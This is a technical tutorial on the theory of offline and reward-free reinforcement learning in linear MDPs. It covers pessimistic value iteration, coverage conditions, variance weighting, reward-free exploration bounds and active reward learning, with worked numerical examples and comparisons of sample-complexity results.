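A planner with a fixed dataset cannot test a promising policy before committing to it, so any guarantee has to come from how it uses the data it has. The argument for pessimism is easiest to follow when the planner knows the transitions and estimates only the reward. With unknown transitions, the regression is harder but the argument is almost the same.

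### Known transitions and an estimated reward

Write r̂ = φᵀθ̂ for the estimated reward and r̃ = max{r̂ − ασ, 0} for the pessimistic reward. Suppose that the error bound |r̂ − r| ≤ ασ holds at every state-action pair, as it does with high probability. Then

r − 2ασ ≤ r̃ ≤ r.

The upper limit holds because r̂ − ασ is at most r and true rewards are nonnegative. The lower limit holds because r̂ is at least r − ασ and the penalty subtracts another ασ.

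Let V(π; r) be the value of policy π from the starting state when the rewards are r, and let W(π) be the total width along its path, Σ_h E_π[σ(s_h,a_h)]. Let π* be the best policy for the true rewards and π̂ the best policy for the pessimistic ones, which the planner can compute because it knows the transitions. Then

V(π̂; r) ≥ V(π̂; r̃) ≥ V(π*; r̃) ≥ V(π*; r) − 2αW(π*).

The true value of π̂ is at least its pessimistic value because r̃ never exceeds r. The middle inequality holds because no policy has a higher value than π̂ when the rewards are r̃. The last inequality holds because r̃ is at most 2ασ below r at each step along the path of π*. The true value of π̂ is therefore at most 2αW(π*) below that of π*. With discounting, W(π*) is 1/(1−γ) times the average width under the occupancy of π*.

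This bound does not include W(π̂), the width along the planner's own path. For a planner that maximises r̂ directly, the same steps give a loss of at most αW(π*) + αW(π̂), because overestimated rewards on its own path can also make it choose a worse one. Nothing keeps W(π̂) small, and maximising r̂ tends to select pairs where r̂ is too high. Subtracting the penalty removes the αW(π̂) term but doubles the αW(π*) term.

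The same argument works for any policy π, so the planner loses at most 2αW(π) relative to π. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the planner still does nearly as well as the best policy among those the data cover well.

In the three-direction example, the pessimistic planner gives up 0.1 in reward by choosing the first direction. With λ = 1 and α = 1.36, the bound on this loss is 2 × 1.36 × 0.302 = 0.82, which is correct but useless because the best direction is worth only 0.6. With λ = 0.01, the bound falls to 0.36. The planner still narrowly chooses the first direction, whose pessimistic reward is 0.44, compared with 0.42 for the runner-up. In an episode of ten such choices, it would collect 5 out of a possible 6, and the bound on its loss would be 3.6. Before acting, the planner can calculate its pessimistic value of 4.4, which is a lower bound on the true value.

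### Why raw averages fail

Suppose that one option pays 1 with probability 0.5 and has 100 trials. Fifty others pay 1 with probability 0.4, and each has a single trial. At least one of the fifty almost certainly has an average of 1, since the probability that none of them pays is 0.6⁵⁰, less than one in a hundred billion. A planner that ranks options by raw average picks such an option and estimates its expected reward as 1, when it is actually 0.4. More trials of the first option would not help. If the fifty options paid with probability 0.1, the planner would still choose one of them 99.5% of the time, and its expected reward would then be 0.4 lower than with the first option.

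By Hoeffding's inequality, if we subtract 1.86/√n from each option's average over n trials, then with probability at least 95% none of the 51 resulting scores is an overestimate. The amount subtracted is 1.86 times the tabular width without a ridge penalty. The well-measured option then scores about 0.31 and the other fifty drop to 0, so pessimistic planning selects the correct option. With 5,000 one-trial options, the multiplier would rise only to 2.40 and the choice would stay the same.

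### PEVI, step by step

When the transitions are unknown too, the planner has to estimate values from the same data. Jin and colleagues (2020) do this with pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). The dataset has K trajectories of H steps, and each step records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The actions can come from any source, even an adversary, as long as the rewards and next states follow the MDP.

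PEVI sets V̂ = 0 after the end of the episode, then works backwards from the last step. At each step h, it does the following:

1. It takes the K records of step h and fits r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) to the features by ridge regression. The prediction φᵀŵ_h estimates the reward plus the expected value of the next state.
2. It subtracts β times the width σ_h, which it computes from the Gram matrix Λ_h of those records.
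3. It clips the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the largest total reward still available. This gives Q̂_h(s,a).
4. In each state, the policy π̂_h takes the action with the largest Q̂_h, and that largest number becomes V̂_h(s).

The regression for step h−1 uses V̂_h, so the penalties propagate backwards. An action that leads to poorly covered states receives a low value even if the dataset contains that action thousands of times. Errors would propagate in the same way, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason to penalise rarely visited pairs during value iteration itself.

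The penalty, the clipping and the maximum make V̂_h non-linear in the features. The regression is still correctly specified, because in a linear MDP the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in φ. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that this property allows PEVI to subtract a penalty inside the recursion. Under the weaker assumption of Bellman completeness, where the model class only has to contain the one-step updates of its own members, a penalised value may lie outside the class. One alternative to the penalty is to use the lowest action-values that remain plausible.

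### Three sources of loss

Jin and colleagues analyse PEVI through the error of each one-step update,

ι_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + E[V̂_{h+1}(s′)] − Q̂_h(s,a),

which is positive where Q̂_h is too low. The loss of π̂ is then exactly the sum of three terms:

- **Spurious correlation**, −Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h]
- **Intrinsic uncertainty**, Σ_h E_π*[ι_h]
- **Optimisation error**, Σ_h E_π*[Q̂_h(s_h, π*) − Q̂_h(s_h, π̂)]

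In the last line, Q̂_h(s, π) is the average of Q̂_h over the actions that π takes in s. The optimisation error is never positive here, because π̂ takes the action with the largest Q̂_h. Intrinsic uncertainty concerns the path of π*, which does not depend on the data. Spurious correlation is the harmful term for a planner without a penalty, because its policy favours actions whose estimated values are too high, as in the example of the fifty one-trial options.

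If the regression at every step is off by at most βσ_h, then subtracting the penalty gives 0 ≤ ι_h ≤ 2βσ_h everywhere. Clipping at 0 cannot cause an overestimate because true values are never negative, and the upper limit never takes effect because the penalised estimate is already below the true update. The spurious correlation is therefore at most zero, and the intrinsic uncertainty is at most 2βW(π*). With known transitions, ι_h is r − r̃, so this argument generalises the earlier proof.

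The main theorem supplies the multiplier. With λ = 1 and β = c·dH·√(log(2dHK/δ)), where c is a constant, Jin and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, PEVI loses at most

2β Σ_h E_π*[σ_h(s_h,a_h)]

from every starting state.

### What it means to cover one policy

This theorem does not use the elliptical potential lemma, which limits widths only at points a learner adds to its data. W(π*) depends on widths at points the best policy would visit, and a fixed dataset may contain none of them. Any rate in K therefore requires an assumption about coverage.

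For the policy that collected the data, coverage comes almost for free. The squared widths at the K recorded points of step h, all measured with the final Gram matrix, sum to the trace of Λ_h⁻¹(Λ_h − λI), which is at most d. Their average is at most d/K, with no logarithm. Now suppose that a policy π visits each pair at most C times as often as the dataset contains it. Its average squared width is at most Cd/K, so its average width is at most √(Cd/K), and

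W(π) ≤ H√(Cd/K).

The factor C is the concentrability coefficient of π. Single-policy coverage means that C is finite, and preferably small, for one good policy, without any condition on the others. Jin and colleagues state a version for features,

Λ_h ⪰ I + cK·E_π*[φφᵀ],

where A ⪰ B means that A − B has no negative eigenvalue. In every direction, the dataset must then hold at least a fraction c of what K trajectories of the best policy would have provided. Multiplying W(π*) by β ≈ dH gives their rate of d^{3/2}H²/√K. If the best policy's features at each step span only a few dimensions, the rate improves to dH²/√K.

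The data does not have to come from a good policy. In the three-direction example, 10% of the labels are for the best option, so C is 10, and PEVI can find a better policy than the one that produced the data. Over several steps, C can stay small or grow quickly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) considers a process with one state and two actions, where the data comes from random choices. Each action makes up half the records at every step, so C is 2 for any horizon H. Importance sampling reweights whole trajectories, so its weights can reach 2ᴴ, about a million for 20 steps. If every sequence of actions led to a different state, C would also be 2ᴴ, and PEVI would have no advantage over importance sampling.

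Older analyses assumed more coverage. The 2025 review by Yin and colleagues ranks the assumptions from strongest to weakest: a minimum frequency for every reachable pair, a finite C for every policy, and coverage of one optimal policy, which they consider about the weakest that allows accurate learning. In a linear MDP, the number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to C. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model with only five features that still requires an enormous dataset because C = 10,000, and concludes that coverage usually limits offline learning more than model complexity does.

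### No algorithm can avoid the width

Jin and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is a linear MDP and a dataset on which the expected ratio of the loss to W(π*) is at least a constant. This lower bound means that PEVI is optimal up to the factor β, which is of order dH.

In the hard case, only the first action affects the total reward. It leads either to a good state, with reward 1 at every remaining step, or to a bad state, with reward 0, and the process never leaves the state it reaches. Two versions of this MDP differ only in which of two actions is more likely to reach the good state. If the two probabilities differ by about 1/√n, where n is the number of records for each action, no method can reliably tell the versions apart.

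If two actions succeed with probabilities 0.55 and 0.50 and each has 100 records, the worse action has more successes about 24% of the time. At H = 11, choosing it lowers the expected return by 0.5. Pessimism does not help here, because the dataset covers both actions equally well.

### Why β is larger than α

In PEVI, the target of each value regression depends on the same data as the regression itself. The algorithm has already used the trajectory that contains s′ to compute V̂_{h+1}, so the noise in r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) no longer has mean zero given the features, and the self-normalised bound does not apply directly.

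For a value function fixed in advance, the bound would give a multiplier of about √d·H, since values range up to H. To allow for every value function that PEVI could produce, the proof applies the bound to each member of a cover, a finite set of functions such that every possible V̂ is close to one of them. This adds the logarithm of the cover's size to the squared multiplier.

That logarithm is of order d². *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) attributes about d to the linear value functions and about d² to the penalties, which depend on a d × d Gram matrix. The penalties therefore cause the extra √d that turns √d·H into dH.

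The difficulty also arises outside offline learning. In a linear MDP, the parameter being estimated changes with the data-dependent value function. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) contrasts this with linear mixture MDPs, where the unknown transition parameter is the same for every value function.

Jin and colleagues remove the dependence by splitting the trajectories into H equal parts and using a different part for each step, so that V̂_{h+1} is independent of the records in the regression at step h. The multiplier falls to √d·H, but each regression has only K/H records, so the widths are about √H times larger. Splitting therefore tightens the bound when H is smaller than d. With 100 features and ten steps, the bound improves by a factor of about 3.2, but with ten features and 100 steps it worsens by the same factor.

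Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, avoid splitting by writing V̂ as V* + (V̂ − V*), where V* is the optimal value function. V* does not depend on the data, so its part of the error needs only the multiplier √d·H. The difference V̂ − V* depends on the data and needs a cover, but it shrinks like 1/√K, so its contribution is negligible when the dataset is large enough. V* appears only in the proof, and the algorithm, LinPEVI-ADV, is PEVI with a smaller β. If the features take only M different values, √(log M) can also replace the factor √d, which reduces the factor from 13.9 to 2.3 for 192 one-hot pairs.

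This proof, however, requires the dataset to cover every feature direction, including those that no good policy uses. Xiong and colleagues assume that κ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average φφᵀ in the data at any step, is positive, and they need K of order d²H²/κ. In the three-direction example κ is zero, so their theorem does not apply, although PEVI's theorem still does.

### Giving noisy records less weight

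PEVI gives every record the same weight, although some next values are much harder to predict than others. A transition that always leads to the same state adds no noise to the regression target, while one that leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or 20 adds noise with variance 100. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (Yin, Duan and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes variance-aware pessimistic value iteration (VAPVI), which divides each squared error in the regression by an estimate of this variance, with a minimum of 1.

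The variance is the mean of V² minus the square of the mean of V. Both means are linear in the features, so VAPVI estimates them with two more ridge regressions on a separate half of the data. It then builds the Gram matrix from φφᵀ divided by the variance. The main multiplier falls to about √d, and the horizon enters only through the weighted widths. Since the variance is at most H², a weighted width is at most H times the ordinary one.

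The variance at a single step is usually smaller than H². By the law of total variance, the variances along an episode add up to the variance of the total reward under the optimal policy, which is at most H². A typical step therefore contributes about H, and the dependence on the horizon improves from H² to H^{3/2}. If all transitions are deterministic, and we ignore the minimum variance of 1, only a smaller term remains and the loss falls like 1/K instead of 1/√K.

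Xiong and colleagues found a gap in this analysis. The variance estimates and the regression both use V̂_{h+1}, which depends on the data, but the proof ignores this dependence. Assuming independent records at different steps would close the gap, but records from one trajectory are not independent. Their method, LinPEVI-ADV+, combines variance weights from a separate dataset with the split around V* and reaches the same main rate without that assumption. They also prove a lower bound that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors for large K.

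The table compares the methods when the dataset covers the best policy with C = 1. The third column gives the number of trajectories needed for a loss of 1 out of 10 in a problem with d = 8 and H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Loss | Trajectories | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic reward only | dH/√K | 6,400 | Known transitions |
| PEVI | d^{3/2}H²/√K | 5.1 million | None |
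| PEVI with data splitting | dH^{5/2}/√K | 6.4 million | None |
| LinPEVI-ADV | dH²/√K | 640,000 | κ > 0 and K of order d²H²/κ |
| LinPEVI-ADV+ | dH^{3/2}/√K | 64,000 | κ > 0 and K of order d²H⁶/κ |

Going from known to unknown transitions multiplies the number of trajectories PEVI requires by dH², or 800 here. This explains why Xiong and colleagues can treat reward noise as a minor addition when every record has a reward, though it is no longer minor when most records lack one.

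Because κ is at most 1/d, the d²H⁶/κ in the table's last requirement is at least 512 million for this problem, far more than the 64,000 trajectories in the same row. The theorem for LinPEVI-ADV+ therefore describes how fast the loss falls in very large datasets and gives no guarantee for a dataset of 64,000 trajectories.

### Measuring the uncertainty of a whole policy

PEVI adds up the widths of the pairs on a path, which can overstate the uncertainty about the policy's total reward. With known transitions and one reward parameter for all steps, the estimated value of π is φ̄ᵀθ̂, where φ̄ is the sum over steps of the policy's expected feature vector. The error in this value is at most α√(φ̄ᵀΛ⁻¹φ̄), which never exceeds αW(π).

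In the three-direction example, a one-step policy that chooses each of the first two directions half the time has an average width of 0.203. The width of its average feature vector is only 0.160, because errors in different directions partly cancel. A planner can subtract this smaller penalty from each policy's value, and the earlier proof still holds. However, this penalty is not a sum over pairs, so ordinary value iteration cannot find the best policy. The planner can use convex optimisation instead, because the penalised value is a concave function of the policy's occupancies.

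A variant of VAPVI for non-negative features achieves a bound of this form when the transitions are unknown. Yin and colleagues show that in tabular problems it reduces the required number of trajectories by a factor equal to the number of states.

*Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent* (Neu and Okolo, 2024) optimises the average feature vector directly in discounted linear MDPs. The method requires the data to cover only the direction of the best policy's average feature vector. The number of samples it needs for a target loss of ε grows like 1/ε², and the planner does not need to know how good the coverage is. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses a stricter coverage condition, which replaces the inverse of the feature covariance with its square. A direction that accounts for a tenth of the data then gets a weight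 of 100 instead of 10.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly changed the assumptions or the objective, and the loss still falls as 1/√K. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the PEVI argument to objectives that account for risk as well as average reward. The decomposition still applies, but the value functions have a different form, so the proof needs a new cover. *Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends variance weighting beyond linear models, and its method is also minimax optimal in the linear case.

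*Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, 2026) drops the linear MDP assumption. It assumes instead that every deterministic policy has action-values linear in the features, which does not require linear transitions. The algorithm solves one convex regression per step and runs in polynomial time, and the number of trajectories it needs grows like 1/ε². However, the data must cover all deterministic policies, not just a good one.

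Choosing the size of the penalty remains a practical problem. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) reports tests of a tabular planner that subtracts c·√(log(SA/δ)/N) from each reward, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and N is the number of records for the state-action pair. In deterministic grid worlds, every value of c from 0 to 2 led to the optimal policy. In FrozenLake, a grid task with random slips, a large c made the planner perform worse than a random policy because it penalised the few recorded moves that reached the goal.

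The best value there was 0.1. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 0.7, even without allowing for uncertain transitions. The experimenters could choose 0.1 because they could score each policy exactly in the true environment, which a planner with only a fixed dataset cannot do.

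## Exploring before the reward is known

A fixed dataset covers a good policy only if its collector visited the relevant parts of the environment. A learner that can act in the environment can build this coverage itself, even before the reward is chosen. The elliptical potential lemma bounds how many episodes this takes.

### Optimism with observed rewards

The method builds on least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds (LSVI-UCB), an algorithm from the 2019 paper by Jin and colleagues for learners that do observe rewards. LSVI-UCB works like PEVI, except that it adds β times the width instead of subtracting it. Before each new episode, the learner reruns LSVI-UCB on all earlier episodes, then follows the resulting policy and adds the new records to its data.

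Let σ_h^k be the width of the pair visited at step h of episode k, measured before that episode. As in a linear bandit, the computed value is at least the value of the best policy if the error bound holds, and it exceeds the true value of the policy being followed by at most 2β times the total width along that policy's path. Each step has its own Gram matrix, so the lemma applies once per step:

total loss ≤ 2β Σ_k Σ_h σ_h^k + noise ≤ 2βH√(2dK log(1 + K/d)) + noise.

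The noise, which is the gap between the states that occurred and their averages, is of lower order. With β of order dH, the total loss over K episodes is of order d^{3/2}H²√K, up to logarithms. A policy drawn at random from the K episodes therefore has an expected loss of about d^{3/2}H²/√K, and d³H⁴/ε² episodes reduce this to ε. (Jin and colleagues give a figure lower by a factor of H, but their regret bound implies this one.) PEVI has the same rate when its dataset covers the best policy with C = 1, an assumption LSVI-UCB does not need.

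He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, reduce the total loss to d√(H³K), which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, gives noisy records less weight. It acts on optimistic values but also computes pessimistic ones, because the gap between the two limits how far the estimate is from the optimal value function. But the bound also includes a term of d⁷H⁸. For d = 8 and H = 10, that term is about 2 × 10¹⁴, more than the maximum total reward from 20 trillion episodes.

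Both algorithms collect data for one reward. Once the learner is confident that a region has low reward, it stops going there. If the reward later changes, the data may contain little information about the policies that do well under the new one.

### Using the width as the reward

Reward-free exploration separates exploration from planning. The learner first runs K episodes in which it sees only states and actions. It then receives a reward function and must find a policy within ε of the best one without further interaction. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem for linear MDPs by using uncertainty as the reward during exploration.

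Values lie between 0 and H, so a regression prediction clipped to that range is off by at most

u_h(s,a) = min{βσ_h(s,a), H}.

In episode k, the algorithm computes this quantity, u_h^k, from the data so far, and runs LSVI-UCB with the reward set to u_h^k/H, which lies between 0 and 1. The uncertainty serves as both the reward and the usual optimistic bonus, because the learner does not know the transitions and has to estimate how to reach the uncertain pairs.

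Planning makes this better than random exploration. In a corridor of 20 steps, where one of two actions moves forward and the other sends the learner back to the start for the rest of the episode, random actions reach the end about once in a million episodes. With the width as the reward, the state-action pairs just beyond the explored part of the corridor have the largest rewards, and value iteration carries their value back to the start. The learner then goes directly to the edge of the explored part and takes one step beyond it.

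When H = 1, the method reduces to labelling the most uncertain point in a pool, apart from the cap. With longer episodes, the learner cannot pick a point directly, so it picks the policy with the highest expected total uncertainty over the episode.

### A bound on the total width of every policy

Let u_h, without a superscript, be the uncertainty after all K episodes. For any policy π, let U(π) = Σ_h E_π[u_h(s_h,a_h)] be the total uncertainty along its path, which is at most βW(π). With a fixed starting state s₁, the argument of Wang and colleagues is

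(K/H)·U(π) ≤ Σ_k V(π; u^k/H)
≤ Σ_k V̂^k(s₁)
≤ 3β Σ_k Σ_h σ_h^k + noise
≤ 3βH√(2dK log(1 + K/d)) + noise.

The first inequality holds because more data never increases a width, so the final uncertainty is no larger than the uncertainty in any earlier episode. The second follows from optimism, since V̂^k(s₁), the value computed in episode k, is at least what any policy could collect under that episode's reward. The third holds because each step adds at most 2β times the width for the bonus and the regression error, plus β/H times the width for the reward. The last follows from applying the elliptical potential lemma at each of the H steps.

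Multiplying by H/K and inserting β of order dH gives, up to logarithms,

U(π) ≤ c·d^{3/2}H³/√K for every policy π,

where c is a constant. The bound extends from the visited pairs to all policies because the learner always chose the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of uncertainty. If some other policy could still collect a lot of uncertainty, the learner's own estimates would have to be at least as large, and the lemma does not allow that in every episode.

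### Planning for any reward revealed later

The planner now receives a reward r that is linear in the features and runs value iteration on the stored data. Let π̂ be its policy and V̂ its computed value. Whether it adds or subtracts u_h, one line bounds its loss:

- **Width added:** V(π*; r) − V(π̂; r) ≤ V̂ − V(π̂; r) ≤ 2U(π̂).
- **Width subtracted:** V(π*; r) − V(π̂; r) ≤ V(π*; r) − V̂ ≤ 2U(π*).

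The bound holds for every policy, so it covers both U(π̂) and U(π*), and about d³H⁶/ε² episodes are enough whether planning adds or subtracts the width. Wang and colleagues add it. The same data can be used for any number of linear rewards, because β already accounts for every value function that such rewards can produce. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats exploration as a way to gain coverage once and reuse it for all later rewards.

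The sign of the uncertainty term matters if exploration stops early. A pessimistic planner keeps its guarantee relative to the policies that the data cover, whereas an optimistic planner favors whatever remains unexplored, even though it can no longer learn anything by going there.

Suppose the planner now fits the reward by ridge regression, using a noisy label on every explored record, instead of receiving it as an exact function. The reward and transition estimates then share the same Gram matrix and widths. Since α is of order √d and β is of order dH, the reward error at each step is at most about u_h/H. Subtracting a reward penalty therefore adds at most about 2U(π*)/H to the loss, which is a tenth of the transition term when H = 10.

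These results require linear transitions. Wang and colleagues also study a weaker assumption, under which only the optimal action-values are linear in the features. They construct a binary tree in which one of 2^(H−2) final branches leads to a good state, where one of two actions is correct. A learner with 2^H/100 episodes misses that branch at least 96% of the time. Once the reward is revealed, it shows where the branch is, but the learner can no longer go there to find out which action is correct. Any reward-free algorithm therefore needs a number of episodes that grows like 2^H. If the learner could query a simulator at any state-action pair, dH queries would be enough for deterministic problems of this kind.

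### Reducing the number of episodes

For d = 8, H = 10 and a loss of ε = 1 out of 10, the formula d³H⁶/ε² gives 512 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. LSVI-UCB would need about 5 million if it could observe the reward. Later work has removed most of this difference.

Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, save a factor of d with the RFLin algorithm. It explores each step of the episode separately, which lowers β from order dH to √d·H, as data splitting does in PEVI. Exploring the H steps one after another adds a factor of H.

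RFLin also collects less data in directions that are hard to reach, where errors matter less because no policy encounters those directions often. If a direction the learner can reach in every episode needs N records, a direction it can reach in at most one episode out of eight needs only N/64, because its width can be eight times as large. Collecting those records takes about N/8 episodes. The total number of episodes needed for rarer and rarer directions is therefore a finite multiple of the number needed for the easy ones. To steer the exploration, the algorithm gives a reward of 1 at any target pair whose squared width is above its tolerance, and a proportionally smaller reward when the squared width is below it.

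Wagenmaker and colleagues remark that their method also works for rewards that are not linear in the features, provided that the planner can evaluate the reward at every state-action pair and step. The method therefore applies to pessimistic planning, where subtracting the width makes the reward non-linear but the planner can still compute it everywhere.

The scale of the exploration reward also affects the number of episodes. If the reward is c times the width, the chain of inequalities bounds the total width W(π) by (2β + c)/c times H√(2d log(1 + K/d)/K), ignoring caps and noise. Wang and colleagues use c = β/H, which makes the first factor 2H + 1. With c = β, that factor is 3, and the number of episodes falls by a factor of order H². The artificial rewards in an episode can then add up to more than H, so the proof must use capped values. Chen and co-authors introduced this change in 2021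 and reached d³H⁴/ε² episodes for linear MDPs.

*Towards Minimax Optimal Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs* (Hu, Chen and Huang, 2023) combines the larger reward with weighted regression in an algorithm called LSVI-RFE, which uses a smaller multiplier for planning than for exploration. The proof handles the optimal value function separately, as for LinPEVI-ADV, which reduces the multiplier by a factor of √d and the number of episodes by a factor of d. This step treats the reward as fixed, so it suits a reward chosen without looking at the exploration data.

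| Method | Episodes needed | d = 8, H = 10, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB, reward observed | d³H⁴/ε² | 5.1 million |
| Width divided by H as reward | d³H⁶/ε² | 512 million |
| RFLin | d²H⁵/ε² + d^{9/2}H⁶/ε | 11.6 billion |
| LSVI-RFE | d²H⁴/ε² | 640,000 |
| Lower bound | d²H³/ε² | 64,000 |

RFLin and LSVI-RFE both add the width when they plan. RFLin's large figure comes from the second term of its bound, since the first is only 6.4 million. In this problem, RFLin's bound is better than that of Wang and colleagues only when ε is below about 0.04, and its second term is larger than its first until ε falls below about 0.0006. Its better dependence on d therefore helps only when planning must be very accurate.

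The LSVI-RFE bound calls for some caution for a different reason. Its method of controlling the regression weights comes from *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three authors. He et al. found an error in that paper's original proof, in a deliberately over-optimistic value function meant to keep the estimates monotone. The corrected version drops this function and recomputes its values only rarely, as LSVI-UCB++ does. LSVI-RFE relies on a similar monotonicity condition, although only between its exploration and planning phases, and the published correction concerns the earlier algorithm. RFLin reaches the same d² without such a condition.

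### Does it help to know the reward?

Hu and colleagues derive their lower bound from a known lower bound on regret. In some linear MDPs, every algorithm has regret of at least about d√(H³K) over K episodes. If an algorithm could find an ε-optimal policy in far fewer than d²H³/ε² episodes, a learner could run it first and then follow its policy, with less regret than the known bound allows.

The bound applies even to learners that know the reward while they explore. Wagenmaker and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of d²H²/ε² for such learners, and concluded that knowing the reward does not improve the dependence on d. Their hard case starts from a linear bandit whose actions are all the unit vectors, where the learner must identify the signs of d small reward parameters. They then encode these unknown signs in the transitions of a linear MDP with known rewards, so knowing the reward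 does not reveal them.

This applies to the worst-case linear MDP. In tabular problems, knowing the reward does help. If we ignore H and ε, a learner with S states and A actions needs about SA episodes when it knows the reward and S²A when it does not. With 48 states and four actions, that is 192 episodes and 9,216 episodes. The linear bound, with d = SA, gives 36,864, which is too pessimistic in both cases.

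Reward-agnostic exploration is an intermediate case in which the rewards come from a limited list, fixed in advance but hidden from the learner until exploration ends. The planner then has to predict only a few fixed value functions accurately, so the number of episodes needed again scales roughly with SA. Li and co-authors achieved this in 2023 with a method that explores to get good coverage for an offline planner, then plans pessimistically with an offline algorithm that subtracts a penalty. It needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for a list of rewards and S²AH³/ε² for all rewards at once, but these rates hold only when ε is very small.

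*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) relaxes that restriction. The earlier method starts several learning algorithms from scratch, while the new one runs a single algorithm on a sequence of constructed rewards and reuses its samples throughout. The new bounds have the same leading terms and smaller lower-order terms. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for reward-free exploration when transitions differ from step to step.

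Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly taken reward-free exploration into other settings, and d²H⁴/ε² appears to remain the best bound for linear MDPs. The 2025 review by Yin and colleagues describes a method for applications where it is hard to change the policy often. It explores in only H batches, one for each step of the episode, and needs d²H⁵/ε² episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the theory to kernel models, which can have infinitely many features, with an effective dimension in place of d. This dimension depends on the data distribution, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out, so it may differ between exploration and planning. How to design exploration that controls it is still partly an open question.

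### Asking for noisy rewards after exploring

Labelling every explored record would take H labels per episode, or 6.4 million in the example even with LSVI-RFE. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) explore without rewards and then ask a human teacher about a small selection of the visited pairs. The number of questions does not depend on ε.

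They assume that the true reward at each pair is either 0 or 1. The teacher answers "good" or "bad" at random, with a probability f(s,a) of answering "good", and the true reward is 1 exactly when f(s,a) is above 1/2. The key assumption is a margin Δ > 0 such that

|f(s,a) − 1/2| > Δ at every pair.

For example, if the teacher is right at least 80% of the time everywhere, Δ can be 0.3. The learner does not need to know f precisely, because any estimate within Δ of f is on the correct side of 1/2, and rounding it recovers the reward exactly.

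To choose its questions, the learner repeatedly takes the pair in the pool whose answer probability is most uncertain given the pairs already chosen. In the linear case, this is essentially the widest-point rule, which brings every width in the pool down to about √(d/B) after B questions. With α of order √d, the error is about d/√B, and it falls below Δ once B reaches about d²/Δ². The learner repeats this for each step of the episode, so the total is

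H·d²/Δ² questions, up to logarithms.

For d = 8, H = 10 and Δ = 0.3, this is about 7,100. The choice of pairs does not depend on the answers, so the teacher can receive all the questions for a step in one batch. Kong and Yang also prove the result for general model classes, replacing d with the larger of two complexity measures. One is the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of points can remain informative, and the other is based on the size of a cover.

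Without the margin, the count would depend on ε. If rewards could take any value between 0 and 1, the learner would need an error of about ε/H at each step, and the same calculation gives d²H²/ε² questions per step. In the example, the total is 64,000 for ε = 1 and 6.4 million for ε = 0.1. With the margin, it is 7,100 for both. A small margin can remove this advantage. With Δ = 0.05, the count is 256,000, so estimating the reward directly would take fewer questions at ε = 1.

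Kong and Yang tested the method on a small tabular problem with linear rewards. With active questions, it found a policy within 0.02 of the best after about 70 answers, compared with about 200 for passive learning. As the theory predicts, a larger margin reduced the average error, from 0.05 at Δ = 0.02 to 0.005 at Δ = 0.1 with the same number of questions.

The result does not cover continuous rewards, although an extension handles a fixed number of evenly spaced reward levels. It also excludes state-action pairs on which the teacher is close to undecided. Because the teacher's majority answer defines the true reward, a teacher who is usually wrong about a pair violates no assumption, and the learner will reproduce the mistake.

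A reward that is correct throughout the pool may still be wrong at pairs outside it that a new policy might visit. Kong and Yang rule this out in linear MDPs by requiring non-negative features, which make each pair a mixture of d hidden states, and by asking about randomly chosen actions in the visited states. For linear answer models, their bound on the number of episodes is of order A²d⁸H⁴/ε², which is about 2.7 trillion in the example if there are four actions. Their method therefore needs fewer labels, but its guarantee on exploration is far weaker.

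Their planner adds the width after exploration of this kind. For a fixed tabular dataset, Kong and Yang ask questions in the same way but subtract the width, following PEVI. A pair with no records gets a penalty larger than any possible value, so a wrong reward there cannot lead the planner to choose it. In both versions, the width covers only transition error, because with high probability the rounded reward has no error at the recorded pairs.

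## Partly labelled data: penalising a learned reward

In many datasets, only a small share of the records include a reward. The rest still show where actions lead, and a planner needs far more data to learn the transitions than the reward. In the earlier eight-feature, ten-step problem, PEVI needed 800 times as many trajectories when the transitions were unknown. Provable Data Sharing (PDS), from Hu and colleagues, therefore learns the reward from the labelled records and the transitions from all records.

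### The algorithm

Let N₀ be the number of labelled transitions and N₁ the number of unlabelled ones. Each state-action pair has a reward width σ₀, computed from the labelled records, and a transition width σ, computed from all N₀ + N₁ records. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the planner discounts them by γ. PDS has four steps:

1. It fits the reward to the labelled records by ridge regression, which gives θ̂ and σ₀.
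2. It computes the pessimistic reward r̃ = max{φᵀθ̂ − ασ₀, 0}.
3. It assigns r̃ to every record, including those that already had a label.
4. It runs PEVI on the whole dataset, with a penalty of β times σ.

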